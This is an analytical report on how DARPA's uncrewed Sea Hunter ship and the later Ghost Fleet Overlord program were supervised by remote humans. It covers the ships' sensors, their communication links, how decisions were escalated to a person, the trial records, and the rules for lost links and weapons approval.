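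Acoustic sensors for uncrewed ships are now sold commercially. A patent for a *Shipboard auditory sensor* (2019) covers a device that detects other vessels' whistle signals for autonomous ships. In *Acoustic Situational Awareness for USVs*, Ball (2021) describes SonoWatch, an acoustic lookout that the company McQ was supplying for a US Department of Defense customer's uncrewed vessel. SonoWatch detects sound signals and determines what they mean for navigation. Neither source connects its device with Sea Hunter.

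The ship's ability to detect lights and day shapes is the least certain. In *Optical Perception System for Situational Awareness and Contact Detection*, a call for proposals from small companies, Navy SBIR asked for a processor that could detect both in camera data. Benecki reported that contractors were working on a sensor for lights and shapes and planned to install it on Sea Hunter in 2017, but later accounts of the ship don't mention whether they installed it.

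In September, Leidos (2026) listed autonomous perception and compliance with COLREGS among Seahawk's capabilities. Seahawk had also followed its waypoints without GPS. Full compliance requires lights, day shapes and sound signals, but Leidos mentions none of them, so its statement is weak evidence that these gaps have closed.

Even a ship that recognized every official signal would meet situations that fit none of its categories. Christensen and colleagues cite a vessel on fire and a flag warning of divers in the water. They tested vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, on 40 harbor scenes. The models had to choose a cautious maneuver to follow until a human takes control, and they did better than simple rules based only on geometry. The team also ran the full system on a vessel in a harbor.

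However, fog remains a problem even with cameras. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) warns that poor images can delay the detection of nearby vessels and hide a dangerous encounter as it develops.

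## How the ship and a human reached each other

A supervisor could reach Sea Hunter by satellite or, at close range, by line-of-sight radio. The radio's range depends mostly on the height of the antennas, because the curve of the Earth blocks the signal. With one antenna 15 meters above the water and the other at 30 meters, for example, the limit is about 21 nautical miles.

The radio would suit a supervisor on a nearby ship. At DARPA's 2016 roundtable, Littlefield said the operator would sit at a shore station for the first tests, but he wanted to be able to move that person to wherever was best for the mission. He suggested that a Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship that carries interchangeable sets of equipment, could control Sea Hunter and treat it as one of those sets, even though it wouldn't fit inside the ship.

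The supervisor connected to the ship through the RSCS, which Leidos finished testing before starting longer autonomous runs (Leidos 2016). The console worked only with Sea Hunter. Littlefield thought a warship controlling several kinds of uncrewed craft shouldn't need a different control station for each, but the Navy's common standards were still evolving.

More is public about what the supervisor sent to the ship than about what the ship sent back. The supervisor sent missions and, presumably, steering commands when somebody piloted the ship remotely. Littlefield confirmed that the ship could report a submarine to the supervisor and relay voice calls from other vessels.

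The best clue to the rest is the Marine Corps landing craft that Leidos also supervised from an RSCS. According to Barton and Brintzinghoffer, a satellite network relayed "command, control and situational awareness data" for that craft. Situational awareness data usually means the vessel's own position and the contacts around it, and Sea Hunter's supervisor probably received something similar. Barton and Brintzinghoffer also list data compression and the ability to cope with "disconnected, intermittent, and limited" communications among Leidos's capabilities. Over such a link, a list of nearby vessels is much easier to send than live video, so the supervisor may have seen the ship's surroundings mostly as symbols on a chart.

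The links also created a security problem, because they were the only way to take command of an operational ship. When a reporter asked how DARPA would keep hackers out, Littlefield said the program was taking the usual precautions, but he didn't think it was doing more than the rest of the Department of Defense.

### A call from another ship

The best-documented form of escalation is a voice call. Officers on different ships use bridge-to-bridge radio to agree on how they will pass each other. The radio has a short range, so a supervisor ashore couldn't hear it directly. Sea Hunter patched the call through its satellite link to a human operator, who could talk to the other bridge. Littlefield said his team chose this over "some kind of a Siri-like artificial voice capability". Breaking Defense and AFCEA also reported the patch, but both relied on Littlefield. The vendor C-AT advertises a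 product as the radio-to-satellite link aboard the vessel, which is weak but separate evidence that the equipment existed.

The ship presumably kept maneuvering under COLREGS while the call went through, because its collision avoidance didn't depend on the radio. Littlefield said that bridge-to-bridge radio is customary and not strictly part of COLREGS. The legally recognized way to arrange a passing is by whistle, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Wants its Unmanned Vessels to Make VHF Calls* (2020), and Sea Hunter couldn't detect whistles when DARPA christened it. An unanswered call therefore didn't change which vessel had to give way, but it could worry the other officer, who might then do something unexpected.

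A supervisor who answered could explain what the ship was about to do or agree to something different. Agreeing to a change was difficult because the planner had no record of the conversation. If another captain asked Sea Hunter to pass on the side its planner had not chosen, and the supervisor said yes, the ship would still follow its original plan and do the opposite of what the other captain expected.

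The Navy wrote in December 2019 that the COLREGS software on its uncrewed vessels could not use information from radio conversations. To keep a promise made by radio, Sea Hunter's supervisor would therefore have had to give the ship a new order or pilot it remotely, within minutes and over the same satellite link. Littlefield didn't describe this step. A cautious supervisor would probably have promised only what the ship was already going to do.

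### Software to answer the radio

The Navy's Topic N201-041 in the Department of Defense's *SBIR 20.1 Program Broad Agency Announcement (BAA)* (2019), which invited research proposals from small businesses, asked for software that could itself hold radio conversations with other vessels. The software would turn speech into text, work out the meaning, pass that to the ship's COLREGS software and speak a reply. The Navy was most concerned about encounters between three or more vessels. COLREGS gives clear guidance for two vessels but doesn't directly specify what more than two should do, so mariners usually settle the matter by radio.

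Companies had until February 12, 2020, to apply. In the first phase, their software had to recognize common calls from native English speakers. The Navy's example was "Sea Hunter, this is Sun Princess; propose a port-to-port passage." (In a port-to-port passage, each ship keeps the other on its left.) The second phase added a real radio, speakers of English as a second language and spoken replies. The Maritime Executive reported that connecting the software to a vessel's navigation system was optional until the third phase, and that the Navy meant to use the result on its medium and large uncrewed ships.

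TDI Novus, a Philadelphia company, describes one resulting system in *Contextual Observations for Natural Speech Characterization On Unmanned Ships (CONSCIOUS)*. In demonstrations on the water in May 2023, CONSCIOUS answered hails, changed radio channels and negotiated maneuvers, including a port-to-port passage and a request to alter course. The company rated the system at level 6 on the government's nine-level scale of technical readiness, meaning a prototype has worked in a realistic setting. It expected the system to reach level 7, a demonstration in actual operating conditions, by the end of 2025.

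As of July 2023, TDI Novus still had to integrate the software with an uncrewed vessel and test it on heavy accents and non-standard phrasing. These are serious gaps for a ship that crosses oceans. Mishearing a proposal and agreeing to it could be worse than not answering, because the other captain would rely on the answer.

### A finished task or a submarine

Some matters that needed a human were much less urgent than a radio call. When Sea Hunter reached its loiter point, a human had to assign the next mission, but Littlefield didn't say whether the ship sent an alert when it arrived or the supervisor noticed at the next check. Either method would work, since a delay would mainly waste time. At Littlefield's estimated running cost, four idle hours would cost about $2,500 to $3,300.

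The ship could also start trailing a submarine without waiting for an answer to its report. The supervisor could let the ship continue or redirect it, and could presumably pass the submarine's position to other forces. A broken link would delay both the supervisor's orders and the position report, and the trail would be of little use until the fleet knew where the submarine was.

### Boarders

A reporter asked what would stop an adversary from stealing the ship, and whether it could send a distress signal. Littlefield answered the first question by pointing to the collision-avoidance software. "In effect, it'll run away," he said, but he didn't say how close another vessel would have to come before it did.

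Sea Hunter could not outrun a fast speedboat. Its top speed was about 27 knots, so a boat doing 40 knots from 2 nautical miles behind would catch it in about nine minutes. Littlefield thought boarders were more likely to disable the ship than to drive it into a foreign port, because they would have no usable controls.

The ship's cameras and satellite link would give people ashore evidence of who had done it. Littlefield called this "attribution". He added that Sea Hunter was a government vessel with sovereign immunity, which protects it from seizure by other countries, and that stealing it would be very provocative. The Navy might also send crewed ships or aircraft if any were nearby, but in mid-ocean there might be none. A destroyer 300 nautical miles away would need ten hours to arrive at 30 knots.

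Littlefield didn't answer the question about a distress signal or say that an approaching boat would set off an alarm ashore. The supervisor could have seen the boarding live only if the link was up and the ship was sending pictures. Otherwise the evidence would have stayed aboard with the boarders.

### Faults and silence

If one engine failed, the ship could continue more slowly on the other. The supervisor could then shorten the mission, order the ship home or have technicians board it, as on the voyage to Hawaii. The autonomy system monitored the machinery and could easily have sent a warning, but no public source confirms that it automatically alerted the supervisor to faults.

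A small failure might not require human help. In a 2017 demonstration that Barton and Brintzinghoffer describe, Leidos's research vessel Pathfinder launched and recovered an underwater drone four times. It missed one recovery on the first attempt, then tried again without help and succeeded.

A failure of the autonomy system would be harder to report. Leidos distributed the software across separate parts, partly so that it could tolerate faults. If the whole system failed, the supervisor might notice only that the ship's messages had stopped arriving. A broken antenna, enemy jamming, boarders or an ordinary gap in coverage could have the same effect.

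The ship was supposed to continue its mission through ordinary gaps. This follows from DARPA's description of the link as intermittent and from Littlefield's statement that the ship could carry out a defined mission "without continued human involvement". But there is no public rule for a link that stayed down. At some point the ship could have kept going, stopped to loiter or headed home, and each choice has a drawback during a trail:

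- **If it kept going**, nobody could call it off, and nobody would receive its reports.
- **If it stopped or went home**, it would lose the submarine. An enemy who knew this could end any trail by jamming the satellite link.

Because of the second drawback, DARPA would probably have wanted the ship to continue, at least until fuel ran low. Littlefield's rule that humans order every change of mission, taken literally, also suggests that the ship would have continued. To regain control, a supervisor would then have had to restore the satellite link or get another ship or an aircraft close enough to use the line-of-sight radio.

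### Which decisions could wait

Simple arithmetic with hypothetical figures shows which of these matters a distant person could handle. Suppose the supervisor checks on Sea Hunter every four hours and the ship travels at 15 knots, covering 60 nautical miles between checks. Another ship appears 6 nautical miles away, and the two are closing at 30 knots.

The ships will meet in 12 minutes if neither turns. With a scheduled check every four hours, the chance that one falls within those 12 minutes is 5%. Hourly checks would raise it only to 20%. The ships would cover the last kilometer in about 65 seconds, leaving someone ashore very little time to look at a screen, understand the encounter and take over. A signal and its reply take only about half a second even through a high-orbit satellite, so most of the delay would come from the person.

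A radio call leaves more room, provided somebody is there to answer it. The ships close by half a nautical mile every minute. If the other captain calls at 6 nautical miles, and the supervisor takes one minute to answer and three more to study the situation, the ships are then still 4 nautical miles apart. That is enough for a conversation and an early turn.

| Decision | What happens while it waits | Can it wait four hours? |
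|---|---|---|
| Turn to avoid a ship | The ships meet in 12 minutes | No |
| Answer a radio call | The ships meet in 12 minutes | No, but it can wait a minute or two |
| Start trailing a submarine | At 5 knots, the submarine moves up to 20 nautical miles | No |
| Call off a mistaken trail | Sea Hunter follows the wrong submarine for up to 20 nautical miles | Usually |
| Send the ship home after an engine failure | The ship may be up to 60 nautical miles farther from port | Usually |
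| Assign the next mission | The ship loiters | Yes |

If the submarine could have gone up to 20 nautical miles in any direction, the ship would have to search a circle of about 1,260 square nautical miles.

The table also shows that checking at fixed times isn't enough. The ship can handle the turn and the trail alone, and the last three decisions can usually wait, but in 2016 a human had to respond to a radio call within minutes, and a supervisor can't schedule when other ships call.

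### Constant or intermittent supervision

DARPA's public descriptions seem inconsistent about how closely anyone would watch the ship. The 2010 version, as Military & Aerospace Electronics reported it, relied on an "intermittent" link. Six years later, Breaking Defense reported that "DARPA envisions constant human supervision". The word "constant" was the reporter's, though it is close to DARPA's own caption for the christening.

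Both can be true if the supervisor is always on watch but seldom intervenes. The radio patch needed a person within reach at any hour and a link that usually worked, which suggests that DARPA had something like this in mind by 2016. The 2010 description mentions neither, so DARPA may have come to expect closer supervision as the design developed.

Leidos's work with other vessels shows that a person on such a watch can have little to do. In its 2017 demonstration, Pathfinder surveyed the seabed over three days with no operator intervention. It made 25 COLREGS maneuvers, 16 for real vessels and nine for simulated ones, and sent a summary of its survey to a remote operator. This is modest evidence, because the survey covered 63 nautical miles at about 7.5 knots, which takes less than nine hours, so the vessel can't have spent most of the three days surveying.

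How busy a supervisor's watch on Sea Hunter would have been depends on the check-in interval and the alarm threshold, and no public source gives either. The check-in interval is how often the supervisor looked at the ship if nothing happened. The alarm threshold is how close a vessel had to come, or how serious a fault had to be, before the ship alerted the supervisor. If every maneuver Pathfinder made for a real vessel had set off an alarm, the operator would have received about five a day, and someone supervising ten such vessels would have received more than 50. With a much higher threshold, the supervisor might learn of a problem too late to help.

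Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. If that watch covers ten ships, as it might under SAIC's early concept of one operator for several, each ship needs less than half of one full-time worker. Constant supervision could still save a lot of labor, but only if each ship needed attention rarely enough for one supervisor to look after many.

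## What the trials showed about leaving the ship alone

Only trials at sea could show how often Sea Hunter would need human attention. For sparse supervision to work, the ship had to navigate safely, accept new missions remotely and run its machinery with nobody aboard, and keep doing all three for months with little human contact. By the end of 2019, Leidos, DARPA and the Office of Naval Research had published far more about safe navigation than about the other requirements.

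### Simulated encounters

Leidos began testing in a laboratory, before Sea Hunter was ready for the water. According to Antanitus, it ran more than 26,000 simulations of more than 750 scenarios, about 35 runs for each. In every scenario the ship met, crossed or overtook another vessel, and it had to give way in some and hold its course in others. Former naval officers who had commanded ships or taken charge of a bridge watch helped write the scenarios. Nobody can simulate every possible encounter, so the team used a statistical method to choose a manageable set.

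The U.S. Naval Institute reports "some 22,000 laboratory scenarios", far more than 750, so it probably means runs rather than separate scenarios.

According to Antanitus, a planner that scored well in the simulations could probably navigate safely, provided that the simulations matched the ship's behavior on the water, the scoring matched what experts considered safe navigation, and the scenarios covered what a ship meets at sea. The reasoning is sound, but he gave no figures for how well these conditions held or how many runs the planner passed. Each test also involved only one other vessel, according to Leidos (2014), so the simulations left out encounters between three or more vessels, for which COLREGS gives the least guidance.

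### The surrogate boat

Leidos next installed the autonomy system on a workboat. Over 42 days at sea, the boat went through 101 scenarios, again with one other vessel, and the system changed course and speed to stay at least 1 kilometer away. Leidos left tests with several vessels or with vessels that behaved like adversaries for later. It didn't publish the closest approach or say whether anyone had to take over.

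The boat then traveled 35 nautical miles through the Gulf Intracoastal Waterway, a channel with shoals, buoys and other traffic. According to Leidos (2015), it had a chart and radar but no preplanned waypoints, and it completed the trip without human intervention. Antanitus told the U.S. Naval Institute that observers were on board.

Accounts of the route differ. Leidos said the boat sailed from Gulfport to Pascagoula, Mississippi, while Antanitus wrote that it started from Biloxi, and the U.S. Naval Institute reported that it then returned to Biloxi. In a straight line, Pascagoula is about 27 nautical miles from Gulfport and 17 from Biloxi, so the distance fits either Leidos's version or a round trip from Biloxi. On any of these routes, the voyage was a demanding test of navigation, but it was short and would have taken three and a half hours at 10 knots.

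Leidos kept the boat, named Pathfinder, and tried new software on it before installing the software on Sea Hunter. Donaldson and Bernier, in *The Evolution of an Autonomous Unmanned Surface Vessel and Software*, describe two seabed surveys that it made in 2017, in more detail than anyone has published about Sea Hunter's own tests:

- **In May**, Pathfinder surveyed for 9.5 hours and had six COLREGS encounters, three with real vessels and three with simulated ones that Leidos fed into the software.
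- **In August**, it made the three-day survey that Barton and Brintzinghoffer's slides describe. Donaldson and Bernier put the work at about 15 hours and count 22 COLREGS maneuvers, not 25.

In August, Pathfinder's crew steered it out of harbor by hand, lowered an instrument into the water and switched on the autonomy system. They then stayed aboard without touching the controls, so "no operator intervention" in Leidos's slides refers to a crewed boat.

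The surveys also exposed two problems that would matter more on a ship left alone. In May, the planner would not start a mission if a waypoint lay inside an area the boat had to avoid, such as the space around an anchored vessel. Far out at sea, this would have left the ship stuck until its supervisor noticed and moved the waypoint. Leidos had fixed this by August.

The August problem had no simple software fix. Pathfinder was correctly avoiding fishing boats and an anchored dive boat, but this repeatedly took it off its survey lines and kept it from finishing its job, so Leidos moved part of the work to a quieter area nearby. People ashore could see the trouble as it happened because two radio systems sent them the boat's displays, along with live video. A supervisor who checked every few hours might have lost most of a day's work before finding out.

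### Sea Hunter with an operator aboard

Sea Hunter first sailed on the Columbia River in Oregon. Its designers had deliberately made it hard to board, with no handrails and no anti-skid coating on the deck. The first trips showed that the testers needed both, according to Pressman, and Leidos added them.

The next trials took place off San Diego and ended on June 22, 2016. According to Leidos (2016), Sea Hunter carried a pilot and met or exceeded every target for speed, maneuverability, stability and fuel consumption. Leidos also said the trials had established confidence in the machinery's reliability in the open ocean, but didn't say how many hours the machinery had run.

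Dillow (2016) reported in *Inside the Navy's New Autonomous Sub-Hunting Warship* that the operator in the removable cockpit was to stay aboard until the system had proved reliable. This was a sensible precaution with a new 135-ton ship, but it limited what the tests could show. An operator in the cockpit can hear an engine running rough, see a fishing net and answer the radio. If that operator never touches the controls, the navigation software has probably done well, but the run is much weaker evidence about whether somebody ashore would have noticed the same things.

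Tests of the sensors and autonomy system began in October 2016. Leidos reported that by late November the ship had completed a mission with several waypoints and "no person directing course or speed changes". That wording doesn't rule out an operator watching from the cockpit. Leidos didn't give the mission's length or the number of waypoints.

Leidos also completed its test of the RSCS that month. The test is the most direct public evidence that a person could give Sea Hunter a new mission remotely. But Leidos didn't say how many missions the supervisor sent, how far away the console was, or whether the orders went by satellite. A test by line-of-sight radio from a nearby pier would have checked the console and the software, but not the link the ship would use in mid-ocean.

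Between February and September 2017, Sea Hunter passed three tests of COLREGS compliance. DARPA described the tests as progressively more challenging and their scenarios as "operationally realistic", but it didn't publish the number of encounters, the standard for passing or the number of times an operator stepped in.

A later project at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) gives some idea of how people judged such tests. According to APL, experts used to stand on the bridge of an uncrewed ship and grade its maneuvers by hand. They sometimes disagreed about when and how sharply it should turn, with some wanting 25 degrees and others 30. The laboratory therefore built a scoring tool, the Performance Analysis Toolset, which several Navy programs have used, including those for Sea Hunter and its sister ship.

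In 2023 the laboratory was still checking the tool against human judgment. It planned to have uncrewed ships perform the same exercises as Navy officers in training, and to have instructors grade both without knowing which was which. Early results showed some correlation between the tool's scores and the instructors', and the team was working to fix the areas where they disagreed. So nearly six years after Sea Hunter passed its last COLREGS test, the Navy had no settled measure of whether such a ship handled traffic as well as a trained officer. The lack of such a measure is no reason to dismiss the 2017 results, since naval schools also grade their students by expert judgment, but it does mean that a pass can't be converted into an error rate.

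Other trials examined what the ship could carry. In September 2016 it worked with TALONS, a DARPA project for towing sensors through the air behind a ship, and in August 2017 it carried equipment for dealing with mines. It operated around aircraft carriers, destroyers and submarines in the Navy's Trident Warrior exercises of 2017 and 2018, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. DARPA's closing account of the program mentions no test in which Sea Hunter trailed a submarine. Such a test would have shown whether the ship could start and maintain a trail and report back without close supervision.

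### San Diego to Hawaii and back

The voyage to Hawaii came closest to the original concept. Sea Hunter reached Pearl Harbor on October 31, 2018. A Pacific Fleet spokesman told Olson (2018) that the testing there was meant to demonstrate endurance and range and establish "operator trust in safe, reliable operation". The Navy later described the round trip as the first any ship had made autonomously.

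The published dates conflict. A Navy photo caption in All Hands (2018) is dated October 18 but describes the round trip as finished, which is impossible if the ship first arrived on October 31. Professional Mariner's *Autonomous Navy vessel sails from San Diego to Hawaii and back* places the voyage in January, probably because Leidos announced it on January 31, 2019. Seapower's *DARPA Director Praises Navy’s Aggressive Use of Autonomous Sea Hunter* reports that DARPA's director, Steven Walker, placed it in the fall.

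A crewed escort accompanied Sea Hunter in both directions, according to *Navy’s Sea Hunter Drone Ship Has Sailed Autonomously To Hawaii And Back* (Trevithick, 2019). The escort carried 14 support staff, according to Pressman. About 1,500 nautical miles from San Diego, in swells of up to nine feet, one of Sea Hunter's two engines shut down because of the wrong software setting mentioned earlier. Keith Crabtree, a Leidos systems engineer, and several others crossed to the ship in an inflatable boat and had the engine running again in under an hour.

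That is the only boarding with a published length or specific cause. Leidos' *Sea Hunter Reaches New Milestone for Autonomy* (2019) mentions "very short duration boardings" to check the electrical and propulsion systems. The plural implies at least two, but Leidos gave no number, no times and no reason for any particular one. Some may have been routine inspections. Pressman reported that the ten-day return trip passed "without incident", which suggests that nothing broke down but doesn't rule out another check.

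In September, Leidos (2019) dropped this qualification and described the ship as having gone from San Diego to Hawaii "with no personnel on board". Walker's claim that no humans were on board to control it is easier to defend, since the people known to have boarded came to fix an engine rather than to steer.

According to Pressman, the systems that kept the ship on course and away from other vessels worked as intended on the voyage, a round trip that Leidos put at about 5,000 nautical miles. The amount of traffic the ship met is unknown, and there may have been little in the middle of the Pacific.

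The result for the machinery is less favorable. At the 10 knots Sea Hunter had been cruising, 1,500 nautical miles takes a little over six days, while the notional mission was 70 days. With its other engine still running, the ship could probably have finished the voyage without an escort. But a second engine gives less protection against a bad software setting than against a worn part, because both engines may have the same setting. If both had stopped, a repair crew sailing from Pearl Harbor at 15 knots would have taken about two days to arrive. The crew would also have had trouble boarding the ship as Leidos first built it. Pressman reported that the repair would have been all but impossible without the fittings Leidos had added after the first river trips.

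The escort also makes it hard to judge the supervision. Its crew could presumably see the same traffic as Sea Hunter, and its staff were within short-range radio distance. The Pacific Fleet said that the voyage demonstrated endurance "under remote human supervisory control", but the RSCS could be used afloat or ashore, so the supervisor could have been in San Diego or a few miles astern. Neither the Navy nor Leidos has said where the supervisor was or how often that person checked on the ship.

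### From safe encounters to months alone

The table shows how close people were to the ship during each test. For entries marked "probably aboard", the only evidence is DARPA's plan to keep an operator on the ship.

| Test | Nearest people | Longest known run | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations, by 2014 | In the laboratory | Not applicable | Safe navigation |
| Surrogate's coastal voyage, by January 2015 | Aboard | 35 nautical miles | Safe navigation |
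| Sea Hunter's waypoint mission, 2016 | Probably aboard | Unknown | Safe navigation |
| RSCS test, 2016 | Probably aboard | Unknown | Remote tasking |
| Pathfinder's August survey, 2017 | Aboard | About 15 hours over three days | Safe navigation during a mission |
| COLREGS tests, 2017 | Probably aboard | Unknown | Safe navigation |
| Hawaii voyage, 2018–2019 | On an escort ship | About 10 days each way | Safe navigation and, in part, unattended machinery |

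None of these tests lasted for months, and good results in traffic don't show how the ship would hold up over that long. An encounter with another ship is over in minutes, so engineers can repeat it thousands of times in a simulator and vary one detail at a time. Wear builds up with time at sea. A planner can handle a crossing on day 60 exactly as it did on day 1, but by then a pump has run for another 1,400 hours and the antennas have been exposed to salt for two months.

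Even a flawless trip to Hawaii and back would have been weak evidence that Sea Hunter could complete a 70-day mission without needing a person aboard. Suppose that faults needing a person aboard occur at random, on average once every 20 days, roughly the time Sea Hunter spent sailing there and back. A ship with that fault rate would still have a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of completing a 20-day round trip without such a fault, but only a 3% chance (e⁻³·⁵) of completing a 70-day mission without one. One fault in 20 days is also too little evidence that the concept had failed, particularly as engineers could correct the cause before the next voyage.

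Machinery faults can also affect navigation. The planner relied on data about how quickly the ship could turn and accelerate, and both rates change when an engine stops. An electrical fault could shut down a radar. A ship that passes every COLREGS test in good working order may behave differently after a month of small failures. No published trial included COLREGS tests after such a month.

The supervisor's part went largely untested too. On the way to Hawaii, 14 people were following one ship, and they had good reason to expect trouble because it was the ship's first ocean crossing. In service, one person might have to notice a fault on one of several ships after weeks in which nothing had happened, and the trials don't show how well a person would do that.

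A count of human interventions would help settle some of these questions if it separated at least three kinds: an operator taking the controls, a supervisor sending an unplanned order, and a technician going aboard. Neither the Navy nor Leidos has published such a count for Sea Hunter's trials through 2019, though they may well have kept one. The Office of Naval Research didn't answer Professional Mariner's requests for an interview about the voyage, and it had earlier declined to discuss the program, citing operational security.

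The Pentagon was more open about a ship from another program, Ghost Fleet Overlord. In an exercise called Dawn Blitz, that ship operated autonomously for more than 130 hours, or about 98% of its time under way, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. People were in control for the remaining time, a little under three hours. The percentage doesn't show whether that time was one planned departure from port or dozens of short interventions to get the ship out of trouble. Dozens of interventions would be a much bigger problem for a supervisor who checks in only occasionally.

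Sea Hunter didn't make a longer voyage in the few months after its trip to Hawaii. In May 2019, Pressman found that it spent most of its time docked in San Diego and went out about once a month to test hardware and software changes. Leidos reported a demonstration with an advanced sensor that September, again with nobody on board, but didn't say how long it lasted. The sister ship then under construction got an improved control station for test operators, according to Seapower, so its builders still expected to have people aboard during trials.

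Congress remained worried about the reliability of the machinery. In Seapower's *Rigorous Systems Engineering Vital for Ensuring USV Reliability, Admiral Says*, Rear Admiral Casey Moton, who ran the Navy's uncrewed ship programs, acknowledged these concerns and said the Navy would test propulsion and electrical equipment on land as well as at sea.

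## What the Navy required after DARPA

When the Office of Naval Research took over Sea Hunter in January 2018, it renamed the project the Medium Displacement Unmanned Surface Vehicle program (MDUSV) but kept DARPA's phrase. In slides from that year, Barton and Brintzinghoffer list three goals:

1. Demonstrate that such a ship can operate on deployment in the deep ocean, and so make a new class of naval system possible.
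2. Demonstrate long-range autonomous operations "under sparse remote human supervisory control".
3. Establish operators' trust that the ship is safe and reliable.

The Navy's goal for supervision was very similar to the one on DARPA's 2011 list. The Navy added the word "human", which changes little because DARPA's supervisor was always a person. It also added building trust as a formal goal and removed hunting submarines. Trust affects how sparse supervision can be in practice, because an operator who doesn't trust the ship will check on it more often, however good the software is.

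The Navy also had to work out what the supervisor would supervise. DARPA's *Sea Hunter transfers to Navy* mentions both submarine tracking and countermine work as possible missions. Littlefield, the manager of DARPA's program, still regarded command and control as an open question at a Naval Postgraduate School workshop held one February around the time of the handover. He asked participants, among other things, "How do we do command and control?" and whether the ship would sail with other warships or alone. Barton and Brintzinghoffer also ask how much risk the ship may take to complete its mission.

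### Ghost Fleet Overlord

The most complete public rules for supervising a large uncrewed ship come from Ghost Fleet Overlord, a program that did not grow out of Sea Hunter's transfer to the Navy. Inside Defense reports that a Pentagon contracting office released Overlord's draft request for proposals on September 22, 2017, more than three months before the transfer. Defense Daily's *Draft Program Solicitation For Overlord Program USV Phase I Demonstration Plan* (2017) has the same date.

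Overlord belonged to the Strategic Capabilities Office, which adds new capabilities to existing equipment, according to Military Times' *A classified Pentagon maritime drone program is about to get its moment* (2019). The Navy was the office's partner. In its draft *Overlord Program Phase I Demonstration Plan* (2017), the office expected the work to lay a foundation for the Navy's future medium and large uncrewed ships. The final terms may have differed, but the draft shows what the Pentagon and the Navy had in mind while Sea Hunter was still DARPA's. The Navy later took over Overlord's ships and deployed two of them, Ranger and Mariner, with Sea Hunter and its sister ship.

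DARPA had designed a new ship, whereas the Strategic Capabilities Office had contractors convert existing ones. According to NAVSEA's *New Phase of Ghost Fleet Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessel Testing Begins* (2019), the first two ships converted were commercial fast supply vessels. The office also planned to test equipment for electronic warfare and for attacking ships and more distant targets, so its rules had to cover weapons.

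Each ship had to be able to switch between three modes:

- **Manned:** an operator on board controls the ship.
- **Remotely piloted:** a person elsewhere sets its course and speed by hand.
- **Supervised autonomous control:** the ship runs itself, but a human at the remote station must approve certain actions.

Sea Hunter could also run under supervision or remote piloting, but an operational ACTUV would have had no usable controls on board. An Overlord ship, by contrast, also had to be able to operate with a crew.

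### A supervisor who helps when the ship is stuck

The *Overlord Program Phase I Demonstration Plan* defines supervisory control as human help for software that has become "unable to proceed" by itself because of a technical, environmental, operational or safety problem. The human steps in to return the ship to a state in which it can run itself. The supervisor's role in DARPA's program was closer to choosing the ship's task.

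The two jobs overlapped more than the definition suggests. Elsewhere in the draft, a human supervisor can monitor the ship's condition, give it new waypoints and objectives, take direct control of it and authorize the use of its payload. DARPA's supervisor could already do all of this except authorize the use of a payload. The definition therefore mainly adds a duty, which is answering calls for help.

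That duty depends on the link, so if the software gets stuck during an outage, nobody can help until the link returns. The Strategic Capabilities Office recognized this limit and required software that could cope with unexpected outages and jamming. It also wanted the ship to finish complex missions with "minimal human interaction", which is close to what DARPA meant by "sparse".

Operators at a center on shore or on another ship would hold tactical control of the unmanned ship "at all times". Tactical control is the military authority to direct a unit's movements for an assigned task. The operators would remain responsible for the ship even when they were not in contact with it, much as a captain remains in command while asleep. A commander could transfer tactical control to another command, and the ship was supposed to accept orders only from the center that held tactical control.

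Overlord put dedicated operators on a command's staff and made that command permanently responsible for the ship. ACTUV's public descriptions are much vaguer about who was responsible. Intermittent monitoring could still fit Overlord's rule, because a center can hold tactical control of a ship it hasn't heard from for six hours. The draft doesn't set a minimum interval between checks.

The Navy required that one person be able to monitor and control a ship, and "ideally" one person could supervise several. SAIC had hoped for the same in its early concept for ACTUV.

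Under the Overlord draft, the government would also test each ship during the first phase on a series of courses at sea, with up to six other vessels within a nautical mile of its projected track. It would count how often a human had to intervene to judge the software's maturity. DARPA's 2011 notice had no such measure. However, the Overlord draft doesn't set a passing score, so a contractor couldn't tell how many interventions would be too many.

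### Lost links and human approval

Under the Overlord draft, a ship that lost its link would continue its mission but might be unable to carry out tasks that needed human approval. When the link returned, the software would make any necessary adjustments. DARPA never published an equivalent rule for Sea Hunter.

The most important approval concerned weapons. The operations center had to approve "active prosecution of a target" in every case. If an Overlord ship loses its link while carrying missiles to a launch area, it can keep sailing, avoid other ships and wait in the area, but it can't fire until someone at the center gives permission.

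An enemy could therefore stop an attack by jamming the link, even though the ship kept going. Sea Hunter's mission was less vulnerable to jamming because the ship could probably keep trailing a submarine while out of contact. The Strategic Capabilities Office tried to reduce Overlord's vulnerability by requiring links that were hard to jam or detect. Each ship needed at least two encrypted paths to the operations center and two to other vessels.

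The rule that a ship continues after losing contact has no time limit. Unless the contractor or the mission planner added one, the ship would continue after three weeks without contact just as it would after an hour.

The operator would receive warnings from the ship, and an alert if a machinery failure persisted. The draft also called for the operator to be able to reconfigure the machinery remotely when the automatic system made a mistake. That might have made it unnecessary to send a boarding party on Sea Hunter's first voyage to Hawaii, when a wrong software setting stopped an engine. Cameras and microphones would cover every direction, and a remote operator had to be able to recognize a 7-meter boat at half a kilometer in clear conditions. If the link could carry the video, Overlord's supervisor could thus have looked around almost like an officer on the bridge.

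### Berths on an uncrewed ship

Unlike ACTUV, an Overlord ship needed berths, food, water and sanitation for up to twelve people for seven days. According to the draft, they might take the ship in and out of harbor, refuel it at sea, maintain it and make emergency repairs. A small crew would also ride along during tests.

Berths cost less on a converted supply vessel than on a new ship because the vessel already has room for a crew. But they still use space and weight that DARPA hoped to save.

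The program's end goal was a ship that could operate for 90 days without an embarked crew and without any human maintenance, even routine work such as switching oil strainers. This was at least as demanding as ACTUV, whose notional mission lasted 70 days. Up to four people could still come aboard each time the ship refueled during the 90 days. The range objective was 4,500 nautical miles at 19 knots, which takes just under ten days, so a ship that kept moving at that speed would need to refuel many times.

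The draft's reliability target was also less ambitious than the 90-day goal. The ship had to complete 70% of 30-day missions without any loss of mission capability. If faults occur at random at a constant rate, a ship that just met this target would complete 34% of 90-day missions (0.7³) without such a loss. Not all of the other 66% would need a repair crew, because some faults would only slow the ship down or disable one payload.

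| Question | ACTUV | Overlord draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the ship? | A supervisor who monitors it intermittently | An operations center with tactical control at all times |
| When does a human step in? | To set or change the mission, or to pilot the ship | Also when the software can't proceed |
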